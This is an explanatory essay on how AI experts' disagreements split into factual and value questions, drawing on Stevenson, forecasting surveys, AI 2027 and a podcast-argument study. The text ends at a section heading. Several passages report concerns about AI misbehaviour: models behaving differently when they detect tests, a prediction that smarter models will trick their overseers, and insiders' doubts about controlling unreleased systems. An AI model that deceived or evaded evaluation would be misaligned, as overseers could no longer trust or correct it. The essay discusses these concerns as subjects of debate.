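# Why AI experts disagree about what AI can do, how this differs from disagreement over values, and what policymakers can do about it

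## What is the difference between disagreeing about facts and disagreeing about values?

People who build, test and study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what current systems can do, what later ones will do, and how companies and governments should respond. These disagreements can be *empirical*, meaning they concern what is true, what causes what, or what will happen, or *normative*, meaning they concern what is good, acceptable or owed. Normative disagreement can remain even when the parties agree on all the facts. A single argument about AI policy usually contains both kinds. Separating them is useful because a minister who hears two specialists contradict each other can order more tests if they disagree about facts, but more tests may not help if they disagree about values.

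### One dispute and its parts

One example is the question of whether a company should delay releasing a new model. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models (its most capable ones) until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that screen a model's use for dangerous purposes. Johnson (2026) quotes the passage in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Anthropic separately delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company wanted the time to protect the model's weights (the learned settings that make it work) and improve its alignment (how well it follows its users' intentions and human values).

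Staff at the leading companies disagree among themselves. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who knew the internal debates. Some insiders think researchers can still learn to control the strongest unreleased models, while others want the companies to stop training new ones.

Part of such an argument is about the present, such as whether the model can find and exploit a flaw in a bank's software, and how often the classifiers stop someone who asks it to. Testers can answer these questions, at least roughly, but they cannot yet test what the model's successors will do. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", a prediction about systems more capable than any the companies now have.

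Experts can also disagree about a capability's effects in the world. A model that can write working attack code does damage only if somebody gets it to do so and the defenders fail. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the odds of harm from AI depend on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrain their models, and are not fixed. If that is right, the value of delaying a release depends on what the company does with the extra weeks. It also depends on whether a competitor releases something similar in the meantime.

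People who agree on the facts can still disagree about what matters. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and also listed loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption among the risks. Readers who accept all these predictions still have to decide how long a delay in cures they would accept for a given reduction in the chance of disaster, and testing the model can't settle that.

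A single sentence can involve both facts and values. Amodei's stated reason for the release pause was that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". How often a classifier fails can be measured. The right standard depends partly on a prediction of how much damage each failure would do, and partly on a judgment about how much damage is tolerable. Someone who considers the pause unnecessary could be disputing the measurement, the prediction or the judgment.

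People can also agree about the danger but disagree about who should decide. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei ("Yes, absolutely") that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but objects to leaving the pace of development to Amodei, whose company is winning that race.

### Belief and attitude

In an essay he wrote in 1941, the American philosopher Charles L. Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude (*Facts and Values*, Stevenson, 1963). Two people disagree in belief when they hold beliefs that cannot both be true and neither is content to leave the other's unchallenged, as when doctors differ over the cause of an illness. They disagree in attitude when one favours something that the other disfavours or favours less, and neither will let the matter rest. Such attitudes cannot both be satisfied, as when two men plan to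 dine together and one wants a restaurant that the other dislikes.

Empirical disagreement is disagreement in belief. Normative disagreement corresponds only roughly to what Stevenson called disagreement in attitude, because his account is part of emotivism, a contested theory that moral language serves largely to express and influence attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* contrasts emotivism with G. E. Moore's view that moral judgments are beliefs about a special kind of property. On Moore's view, two people who disagree about what is owed hold incompatible beliefs. The distinction holds in practice under both accounts, because people can agree about how the world is and what will happen in it, and still disagree about what to do.

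An argument about what people value can be a disagreement about facts. In Stevenson's example, two men dispute whether most voters will favour a proposed tax. They disagree in belief, even though the subject is voters' attitudes, and a count of votes would show which of them is right. Such disputes are common in AI debates. After Anthropic floated a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the company meant it. "I think he wants to keep going full speed ahead," he said of Amodei in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. This claim about what Amodei wants is true or false, however hard it is to check, and it leaves open whether a slowdown would be good.

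Stevenson thought that most ethical arguments involve disagreement in both attitude and belief. When a union and a company argue about whether workers ought to earn more, they have opposed attitudes to the raise, and they probably also hold different beliefs about the cost of living or the company's profits. Stevenson gives attitude the controlling role for two reasons. First, it determines which facts are relevant. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will dismiss this because it would change nobody's mind about wages today. Second, attitude determines when the argument ends. The union will stop arguing if the company comes to favor the higher wage, even if they still disagree about living costs, but the argument will continue if they agree on every fact and the company still refuses.

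Relevance here is close to what people in AI debates call a *crux*, a question whose answer would change a party's view on the larger dispute. In a dispute over whether to release a model, its ability to help an amateur make a pathogen may well be a crux, but its ability to write good sonnets is not.

How far would agreement on the facts carry people towards agreement on values? Quite often some way, since attitudes tend to follow beliefs; a child stops wanting to touch a live coal on learning that it burns. But Stevenson held it possible that two people could share all their beliefs, make no error, overlook no evidence, and still differ because of temperament, upbringing or social position. Whether this is likely in practice he declined to say. He allowed the hope that shared facts will always bring shared values only as a working assumption, useful because it sends people looking for the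 discrepancies in their beliefs. (His conclusion that some moral disputes may have no rational resolution apparently cost him tenure at Yale, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.)

### What the experts are judging

A *capability* is what a system can do under suitable conditions, as distinct from what it did in one test or does in ordinary use. Suppose a tester gives a model a hacking exercise as plain text, and it fails. A colleague then lets the same model run code and make a hundred attempts, and it succeeds. The colleague used more *elicitation*, which is the prompting, tools, computing budget and tuning that bring out the best a system can do. The failure showed only that the model did not complete the exercise with so little elicitation. The success is stronger evidence about its capability, though someone should still check that the model had not seen the answer in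 training.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare AI systems. It might consist of five hundred programming problems, each with an automatic check on the code. The score is a fact about one model, on those problems, with that elicitation method. Concluding from the score that the model can do a programmer's job requires assuming that the problems resemble the job.

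A *forecast* is a claim about what will happen. It is most useful with a date and a probability attached, so that events can count for or against it. Many AI forecasts are conditional. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that if AI's scaling laws (the observed link between more computing power and more capable models) held for another year or two, the likely result would be "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". A sceptic may doubt that the laws will hold, or accept that they will but doubt the result. Amodei also recalled that people who looked only at what AI could do at the time saw something like the latest consumer app, while others looked at the trend. Two such observers could agree about every existing capability and still make very different forecasts.

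A *technical expert* is a person with specialist knowledge of building, testing or forecasting AI systems. The term covers several kinds of work. Model builders train the systems and see them before release. Evaluators test them, sometimes from inside the company. Anthropic, for example, has given outside groups such as METR and SecureBio what Johnson describes as "employee-like access". Academic critics examine the companies' claims from universities. Forecasters put dates and probabilities on future developments, and may never have trained a model. Specialists in fields where people use AI, such as virologists or radiologists, also count when they judge what a system can do in their field, because they know whether its answer would work in a laboratory or a clinic. Knowing how to train models does not qualify someone to predict how a pandemic spreads, and none of these kinds of knowledge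 determines how much risk the public should accept.

### Four advisers and a threshold

A little arithmetic shows how facts and values combine in the release decision. Let *p* be the chance of harm that a delay would avert, *L* the size of that harm, and *C* the cost of the delay, with *L* and *C* in the same unit. Releasing now adds an expected loss of *p* × *L*. Waiting costs *C*. So the company should delay if

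*p* × *L* > *C*, or, dividing both sides by *L*, if *p* > *C*/*L*.

The threshold is therefore *p*\* = *C*/*L*.

*p* measures only how much the delay reduces the chance of disaster. If that chance is 10% with immediate release and 8% after a delay, *p* is 2%. So a person can think a model is extremely dangerous and still see little point in a short delay. The insiders in Mills who doubt that anyone can fix the control problem presumably expect a few more weeks to achieve very little, and they want training to stop instead.

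If *C* is 1 and *L* is 50, the harm is fifty times as bad as the delay, and the threshold is 1/50, or 2%. Two advisers, Ada and Boris, accept both figures. Ada puts *p* at 10% and Boris puts it at 0.5%, so she advises delay and he advises release. Two others, Carmen and Dev, agree that *p* is 1% and agree on exactly what the harm would be. Carmen sets *L* at 50, but Dev sets it at 200 because he gives more weight to irreversible losses.

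| Adviser | *p* | *L* | *p* × *L* | Threshold *C*/*L* | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 10% | 50 | 5 | 2% | Delay |
| Boris | 0.5% | 50 | 0.25 | 2% | Release |
| Carmen | 1% | 50 | 0.5 | 2% | Release |
| Dev | 1% | 200 | 2 | 0.5% | Delay |

Ada and Boris give opposite advice even though they share the same values, and Carmen and Dev do so even though they share the same estimate of the chance. A policymaker who hears only "delay" or "release" cannot tell which kind of disagreement is behind the advice. The policymaker also cannot tell that Ada and Dev give the same advice for different reasons, Ada because she thinks the chance is high and Dev because of the weight he gives the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a similar case from Stevenson, in which a chess expert opens weakly against a novice, and an onlooker cannot tell from the move alone whether the expert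 thinks it is strong or is being kind. People watching AI debates may well guess wrong about the kind of disagreement. In *What Are the Real Questions in AI?*, Steve Newman argues that apparent clashes of values in these debates often rest on unstated factual assumptions.

New evidence would affect the two disagreements differently. A good test might raise Boris's estimate above 2%, and he would then give the same advice as Ada. The test could not resolve Carmen and Dev's difference in values, but it might lead them to the same advice. They would both advise delay if their shared estimate rose above 2%, and release if it fell below 0.5%, so their values affect the decision only between those two figures. Differences in belief don't always affect the advice either. An adviser who shared Ada's values and put *p* at 3% would give the same advice as Ada.

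The rule is a simplification. *L* depends on facts as well as values. If Dev had chosen 200 because he expected four times as many casualties as Carmen did, their dispute would have been empirical, so it is useful to ask an adviser what a number stands for. *C* also mixes facts and values, since it includes both how much benefit a delay postpones and how much that postponement matters. The formula leaves out Karpf's question of who should decide. It also requires a single *p*, which a policymaker whose experts disagree does not have.

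### Two meanings of "resolve"

Resolving a disagreement can mean two things. *Convergence* means that the parties come to believe the same thing or, in a dispute about values, to share a view of what is good or owed. *Settlement* means that the parties act on a decision, whether or not they agree.

Stevenson's company and union can settle their dispute without coming to agree. The company may grant the raise while still disputing the figures on living costs. Or both sides may go to arbitration because each prefers even an adverse ruling to continued deadlock, and afterwards neither has to think the ruling was right. Anthropic's release pause is this kind of settlement. It determines what the company ships for now, but an employee who thought the pause needless, or far too weak, can still think so.

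People can also come to agree without settling what to do. Two rival companies may both believe that slower development would be safer, yet continue at the same pace because neither will let the other get ahead. According to Johnson, Amodei suggested that Anthropic would not stand by alone while its competitors passed it.

It is an open question whether people who know AI well find it harder to resolve disagreements about facts or about values, and the answer may depend on whether resolving them means coming to share a view or settling on what to do. Disagreements about facts seem easier to resolve because evidence bears on them directly, and Stevenson could not promise the same for values. But nobody can check a forecast about next year's models until next year, and a decision about releasing a model may have to be made before then. Societies also have elections, courts and bargaining, which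 let people act together while their values still differ.

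## What do AI experts disagree about, and how far apart are they?

The best-known disagreement among AI experts is about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI roughly means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, though definitions vary widely. In *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, a talk from May 2025, AI policy researcher Helen Toner deliberately left out both this question and the odds of an AI catastrophe, because she thought arguing about them was not very productive and narrower technical questions would help more. She picked three: how far the current way of building AI can go, how much AI can improve AI, and whether future systems will still be tools.

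### Three technical debates

Toner pictures possible technologies as a tree, with today's language models on one branch. Developers may be able to keep climbing that branch, or they may have to go back and try another. People who expect the branch to go far point out that the previous ten to fifteen years of progress came from many small and medium-sized improvements, without a great breakthrough, so more such improvements might be enough. In 2025, researchers inside the companies also thought they had several new things to scale up, such as training models to reason and to act as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

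Doubters pointed to many recurring problems. Models made things up, did not detect their own errors, and failed unpredictably at tasks they had done before. They learned during one long training run and then from whatever a user gave them, with little learning in between, so they did not get better at a job over six months as a new colleague would. Extra pre-training (the initial phase, in which a model learns to imitate text) was also starting to bring smaller gains, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

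Both camps cited the same chart of AI models' *time horizons*, as measured by the evaluator METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. At a 50% success rate, the horizon was doubling about every seven months, a trend that would reach month-long tasks by around 2030 if it continued. Sceptics replied that a model that fails half the time is not much use, and that METR's tasks were isolated software and reasoning problems, unlike most jobs.

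Progress on this measure has since sped up. In January 2026 the best model had a 50% horizon of about five hours, and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this guess was much too low (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*), because METR had estimated a new Claude model's horizon at about 12 hours, though very imprecisely, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Horizons at a stricter 80% success rate have risen too. In May, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, about double the record of three weeks earlier. That weakens the complaint about unreliable workers but does less to answer the one about artificial tasks, since these were still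 software exercises.

The debate over how much AI can improve AI goes back to the 1960s, when the computer scientist I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at designing machines, and would set off an "intelligence explosion". In 2025 Toner cited modest signs that AI was improving AI. A Google system had sped up the training of one of the company's models by about 1%. Junior researchers told Cotra informally that AI tools made them 10% to 150% more productive, while senior researchers put the gain at 2% to 30%. Toner also listed possible bottlenecks to an explosion: people have to check the AI's work, AI may lack the judgment to choose good experiments, and some experiments have to happen in the real world.

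The evidence is now much stronger. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

AI could double the pace of progress without causing an explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating. Suppose ten equal steps of progress would take a year each without AI's help. If AI doubles the pace once, the ten steps take five years. If instead each step makes the next one twice as fast, the first takes a year, the second six months, the third three months, and all ten take just under two years. Bottlenecks determine which case is closer to the truth, and we cannot tell the two apart from a single estimate of the current pace.

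Toner's last debate was about whether AI will remain a tool. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor view it as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". Toner thinks this is a very reasonable starting point, because nearly all AI in 2025 worked that way, as most technology does. If they are right, who uses AI and for what matters much more than the system's own goals.

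Three things made Toner doubt that it would last. Engineers understand a smartphone component by component, but nobody understands an AI model that way, because training adjusts its billions of numbers until the result works. Some models generate text noting that a situation looks like a test, and may then behave differently, whereas a phone doesn't change its behavior when tested. And companies can make a lot of money from systems that carry out long, vague assignments without supervision. Toner also compared AI to a market or a bureaucracy, which is somewhere between a tool and a new species. It has no mind, but it pushes toward certain outcomes, and people can't simply put it down as they can a tool.

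Longer time horizons have strengthened the commercial incentive to leave AI systems alone, because a company gains more by doing so for a day than for five minutes. People also rarely argue about a tool the way the company insiders in Mills argue about controlling their strongest models. But Narayanan and Kapoor's phrase contains two claims, that we *can* stay in control and that we *should*, and the insiders' worries count only against the first.

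### Two pictures of the future

Two publications from spring 2025 combine answers to these questions into broad views of the future. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story in which AI's impact over a decade exceeds that of the Industrial Revolution. By March 2027 in the story, the best model is a superhuman programmer working at 30 times human speed. The model speeds up AI research, superintelligence (AI far beyond any human) follows, and the United States and China race each other. The story has two endings, one in which people slow down and one in which they keep racing.

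A note later added to *AI 2027* gives 2027 as the co-authors' most likely single year for AGI and puts their medians somewhat later. These are compatible because 2027 can be likelier than any other year even if the years after it together hold most of the probability. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the co-authors, explained that they wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be, and accepted that a specific hypothesis can be worth working out even if it is unlikely.

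In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor take the opposing view, expecting AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because companies have to reorganise around it and face many practical and regulatory obstacles. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, an account of a May 2025 debate between Lifland and Kapoor, stresses that Narayanan and Kapoor do not rule out superintelligence. They do reject the idea that it will arrive within a few years. They also deny that a more capable system is automatically more powerful, since institutions and laws determine what it is allowed to do. Kapoor expects many jobs to turn into supervising and checking AI, while Lifland expects that stage to be brief because AI will come to do the checking better than people.

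An expert could accept everything in *AI 2027* about AI's programming ability and still expect the slow economic change that *AI as Normal Technology* predicts. Lifland called Kapoor's forecast plausible but less likely than his own. Both wanted developers to be more open about what their models can do and governments to be better prepared for shocks to employment. The two teams have since published a joint statement of what they agree on.

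Their dispute over the pace of capabilities is easier to check than the one over the economy. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own predictions and found that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, their takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would still fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

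### What the expert panel expects

Neither team claims to represent the field. The best evidence about a wider group comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's first 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Members of the public and superforecasters (generalists who were accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments) answer the same questions.

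The panel gets a new survey every month. Each question comes with background figures and a rule for deciding the right answer. For a quantity, such as the share of working hours in which Americans use AI, forecasters usually give a median, plus a low and a high figure, each with a one-in-four chance that the truth lies beyond it. The institute ties part of their reward to accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the early surveys.

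In April and May 2026 the institute asked experts and superforecasters about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median expert gave a 25% chance that this happens by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and, on the same assumption, a 50% chance by 2047.

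It is easy to misread the 2050 figure, because it leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not come this century. Multiplying 80% by 50% gives only a 40% chance by 2050. An even chance overall requires the conditional probability to reach 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, and that happens somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (This treats the medians of two separate answers as if one person had given both, so it is approximate.)

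The institute also asked experts how important AI will be by 2040, using the statistician Nate Silver's scale for comparing technologies. On average, they gave a 35% chance to level 8, a "technology of the century" such as electricity. They gave 24% to level 9, which includes agriculture, and 11% to level 10, comparable to the rise of humans. That leaves about 30% for a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, or something smaller.

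The panel had answered the same question nine months earlier. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% went up by more than one level, and 11% went down by more than one level. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. One level can be a big difference, since credit cards and electricity are only one level apart on the scale, so some of the 74% may have changed their minds substantially.

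Later surveys found that experts expect both more danger and more benefit from AI if it progresses rapidly, so those who disagree about its pace are also likely to disagree about its effects. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the institute's next survey, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, from June and July 2026, the median forecast for American life expectancy in 2100 was 85 years with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress.

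### Medians, wording and who answers

Experts can disagree widely around a median forecast. Murphy and colleagues found that 49% of the variation in the early forecasts came from individual experts' own uncertainty and 51% from differences between experts. As an example of an even split, suppose one expert's forecast centres on 2040 and another's on 2060, each with a standard deviation of ten years. The variance within each forecast is 10², or 100. The variance between them is also 100, because each centre lies ten years from the midpoint. The median of the two is 2050, which neither expert considers the most likely year. If discussion led both to centre their forecasts on 2050, half the variance would remain because each expert would still be as uncertain as before.

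Experts disagreed widely on some questions, such as what share of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040 would come from drugs that AI discovered. The top quarter of experts said more than half, and the bottom quarter said less than 10%. People can also give the same number for different reasons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some panellists attributed the high valuations of AI companies to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in much more revenue without more staff.

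The same survey, from late 2025, shows the risk of treating the median forecast as the safe choice. The median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A quarter of the superforecasters had predicted at least 60% by 2030, which the median alone doesn't show.

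The wording of a question can change experts' forecasts by decades. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed thousands of researchers who had published AI papers. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports their median forecast as a 50% chance of AGI by 2047. That question was about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the group asked instead about machines that could fully automate every occupation, the median was 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast.

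LEAP has also had trouble with wording. An early question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and LEAP asked forecasters what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose each description as the best match. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a forecaster who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that everybody will, and only the second thinks there is a real chance that the panel will conclude progress was rapid. The institute corrected its report after readers objected, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. The later AGI question avoids this problem because forecasters give the probability that a majority will agree.

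Critics also complained that anyone who expected less progress had no suitable option, because even the "slow" scenario included household robots that make coffee and AI that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. A member of the LEAP team answered that panellists only had to pick the closest match, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

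LEAP's first respondents differed from the people it invited. About 18% of the people on the original invitation list worked at leading AI labs, but only 8% of the first respondents did. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in the risks of AI, made up 14% of the list and 28% of the respondents. When Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this, the results hardly changed. But reweighting won't help if the lab employees who replied think differently from those who didn't.

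Profession seems to explain little of the disagreement. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts as groups, and most of the disagreement was within each group.

### Forecasters who changed their minds

LEAP's panellists mostly kept their forecasts, but some prominent forecasters have changed theirs considerably. Several, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, pushed their AGI dates back during 2025 and brought them forward again in 2026. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025. Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that by August time horizons were doubling about every 135 days. This was faster than the historical 210 days, but without the big jumps he had thought possible.

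The team behind *AI 2027* now regularly revises its forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They admitted that their method of extrapolating time horizons had "huge weaknesses", one being that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need. In November, after METR estimated Anthropic's speed-up, the team forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed down. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone on the team, had previously given it an even chance of arriving before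 2029.

Over the past year and a half, AI has mostly progressed faster than forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, as did Todd. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months took between six and eighteen.

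Forecasters disagree about what benchmarks measure, so a good record of predicting benchmark scores does not settle the argument about AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes this disagreement as a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who had publicly argued that AGI was decades away. Forecasters who differ in this way can expect the same scores next year and still put AGI many years apart.

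Erdil gave newer figures on 27 November 2026, in a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Patel had himself moved to much earlier dates that month. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert. His median date for full automation was 2040.

| Forecast | Event | Central date |
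|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | An AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
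| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 2116 |

The forecast dates span almost a century, partly because they are for different events. An AI company could replace its researchers years before robots could replace plumbers. The forecasts also look closer when compared by probability than by date. Erdil's median is 13 years later than the date Lifland's team expects, but he still sees a one-in-five chance of something drastic before 2029, so a policymaker who would act on a 10% chance would act on either forecast.

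Experts and the public also differ more about the future than about the present. Anthropic polled its staff and American adults in August 2026 and published the results in October as *The AI expectations gap*. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. But 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of making a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Staff may know something that the public doesn't, or people who expect a lot from AI may be more likely to take a job at Anthropic. The poll cannot separate these explanations.

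## Are arguments about AI really about facts?

Some disagreements between experts may sound moral but come from different predictions about AI, as Steve Newman argues in *What Are the Real Questions in AI?*. He thinks that opponents of AI regulation mostly expect AI to be no big deal in the end, while its supporters expect AI to change the world soon, so neither side can make sense of the other's proposals. One of his examples is the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which reads as an attack on other people's values and names "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" as parts of a campaign against technology.

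Experts' expectations of AI can differ enormously. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen guessed that advanced AI would add a quarter to half a percentage point to America's annual growth. Two months later the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a 15% chance that by 2030 some AI would be able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that would capture the sun's entire energy output. Two people with the same values would want very different laws if one believed Cowen and the other believed Christiano.

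Newman wants the debate to focus on five questions: how much AI will change the world and how soon, whether a catastrophe could come without warning, whether countries can cooperate, whether one dominant power would be safer than several, and whether AIs should have rights. He concedes that we may never discover anything that answers the last one. The fourth isn't purely factual either, since people who agree about which world is safer may still disagree about how much freedom to give up for safety.

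His evidence is a set of quotations. They show that people make different factual assumptions, but not how often people disagree because of those assumptions rather than their values.

### Counting the disagreements

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to pick out 1,943 conclusions that guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast drew about AI's risks and effects. It covered nearly every episode from April 2018 to March 2026, in which guests typically talk for two or three hours.

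The models also listed the premises behind each conclusion and sorted them into five types. An argument about truck drivers could use all five. A *factual* premise is about the present or past (trucking employs millions of people), a *forecast* is about the future (AI will drive most trucks by 2040), and a *causal* premise is about what leads to what (automation lowers drivers' wages). These three types are empirical. A *definitional* premise is about what a word covers (a driver who moves to a worse job counts as displaced), and an *evaluative* premise is about what is good or bad (inequality is a serious harm).

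Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, did each task separately, and a third, GPT-4.1, compared their answers with the source and made the final decision. For 76% of the conclusions, the guest left at least one premise unstated. The models filled in the missing premises by assuming that the guest's argument was coherent. For example, someone who says that AI will destroy jobs, so the government must act, has left out the premise that losing jobs is bad.

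Guests on the podcast stated 95% of their forecasts and 91% of their factual premises outright, but left out about a third of their causal premises and 42.5% of their evaluative ones. Newman, by contrast, thought that the unstated assumptions were mostly factual. Koçak and colleagues suggest that speakers leave their values out because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that those values are uncontroversial.

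Next, the models paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one, even if the two guests had never met. For existential risk (the risk that AI wipes out humanity or does comparable permanent damage), 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions make 9,222 pairs, or 9,182 after excluding pairs from the same person. The models judged that nobody could consistently hold both conclusions in 82% of these pairs. They then looked for *divergences*, or points where the two arguments make incompatible claims. A *root divergence* does not depend on any other, while a derivative one would disappear if the two people resolved its root. For example, two engineers might disagree about whether a bridge will hold only because they disagree about how heavy the traffic is. Their disagreement about traffic is the root divergence.

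| Type of root divergence | Existential risk | Jobs | AI companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 6.7% | 29.6% |
| Definitional | 4.0% | 0.2% | 10.4% |

The first three rows add up to about 85% for existential risk, 93% for jobs and 60% for companionship, so on this count Newman is largely right about the first two debates. But most of the disagreement is not about current facts. In the existential-risk arguments, factual premises made up 38.6% of all premises but only 19.0% of the roots. Forecasts made up 10.7% of premises but 25.7% of roots.

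The jobs debate is mainly about whether automation will again create enough new work to replace what it destroys. The debate about AI companionship depends less on facts. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, said on the podcast that 80% of its conversations make users feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not contest such measurements in his own interview. Better data on users' moods would not resolve his objection, because he prefers real human contact and worries that AI personas are filling dating apps.

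### LeCun against Yampolskiy

The AI pioneer Yann LeCun told the podcast host Lex Fridman that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated and that developers can manage them by proceeding gradually. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy said that controlling superintelligence permanently is as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine. The models' analysis listed seven points where the two arguments diverge, three of which were root disagreements.

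One source of disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy is their forecasts. LeCun expects systems about as smart as a cat to come first, with developers adding guardrails at each stage. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep improving, modify themselves and come into contact with malicious people. They also disagree about cause and effect. LeCun thinks well-behaved AIs could stop any that go rogue, while Yampolskiy replies that an existential disaster allows no second chance. The third source, which the models labelled factual, is about history. LeCun says countermeasures have always followed breakthroughs, and Yampolskiy doubts that this record applies to a mistake nobody survives.

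The other four divergences depend on the first root. For example, LeCun thinks better AI will be safer, just as better turbojets are safer. Yampolskiy thinks a system that can rewrite itself could break any guarantee about its behavior. The models classified this dispute as one that would end if the two men agreed about how gradually AI will develop.

The number of roots depends on how finely one divides the argument. Another reader might count the causal and historical roots as one, because in both LeCun makes a claim that conflicts with Yampolskiy's premise that there is no second chance.

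Yampolskiy and LeCun may also differ over values, although Koçak and colleagues see no such clash because both men regard extinction as unacceptable. Yampolskiy denies that anyone can guarantee safety, whereas LeCun says that people can manage the risk, and both could be right. Airlines manage the risk of crashes without guaranteeing that there will be none. Whether managing the risk is good enough when the loss would be permanent depends partly on how much risk a person will accept, which none of the three roots covers.

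### How far to trust the count

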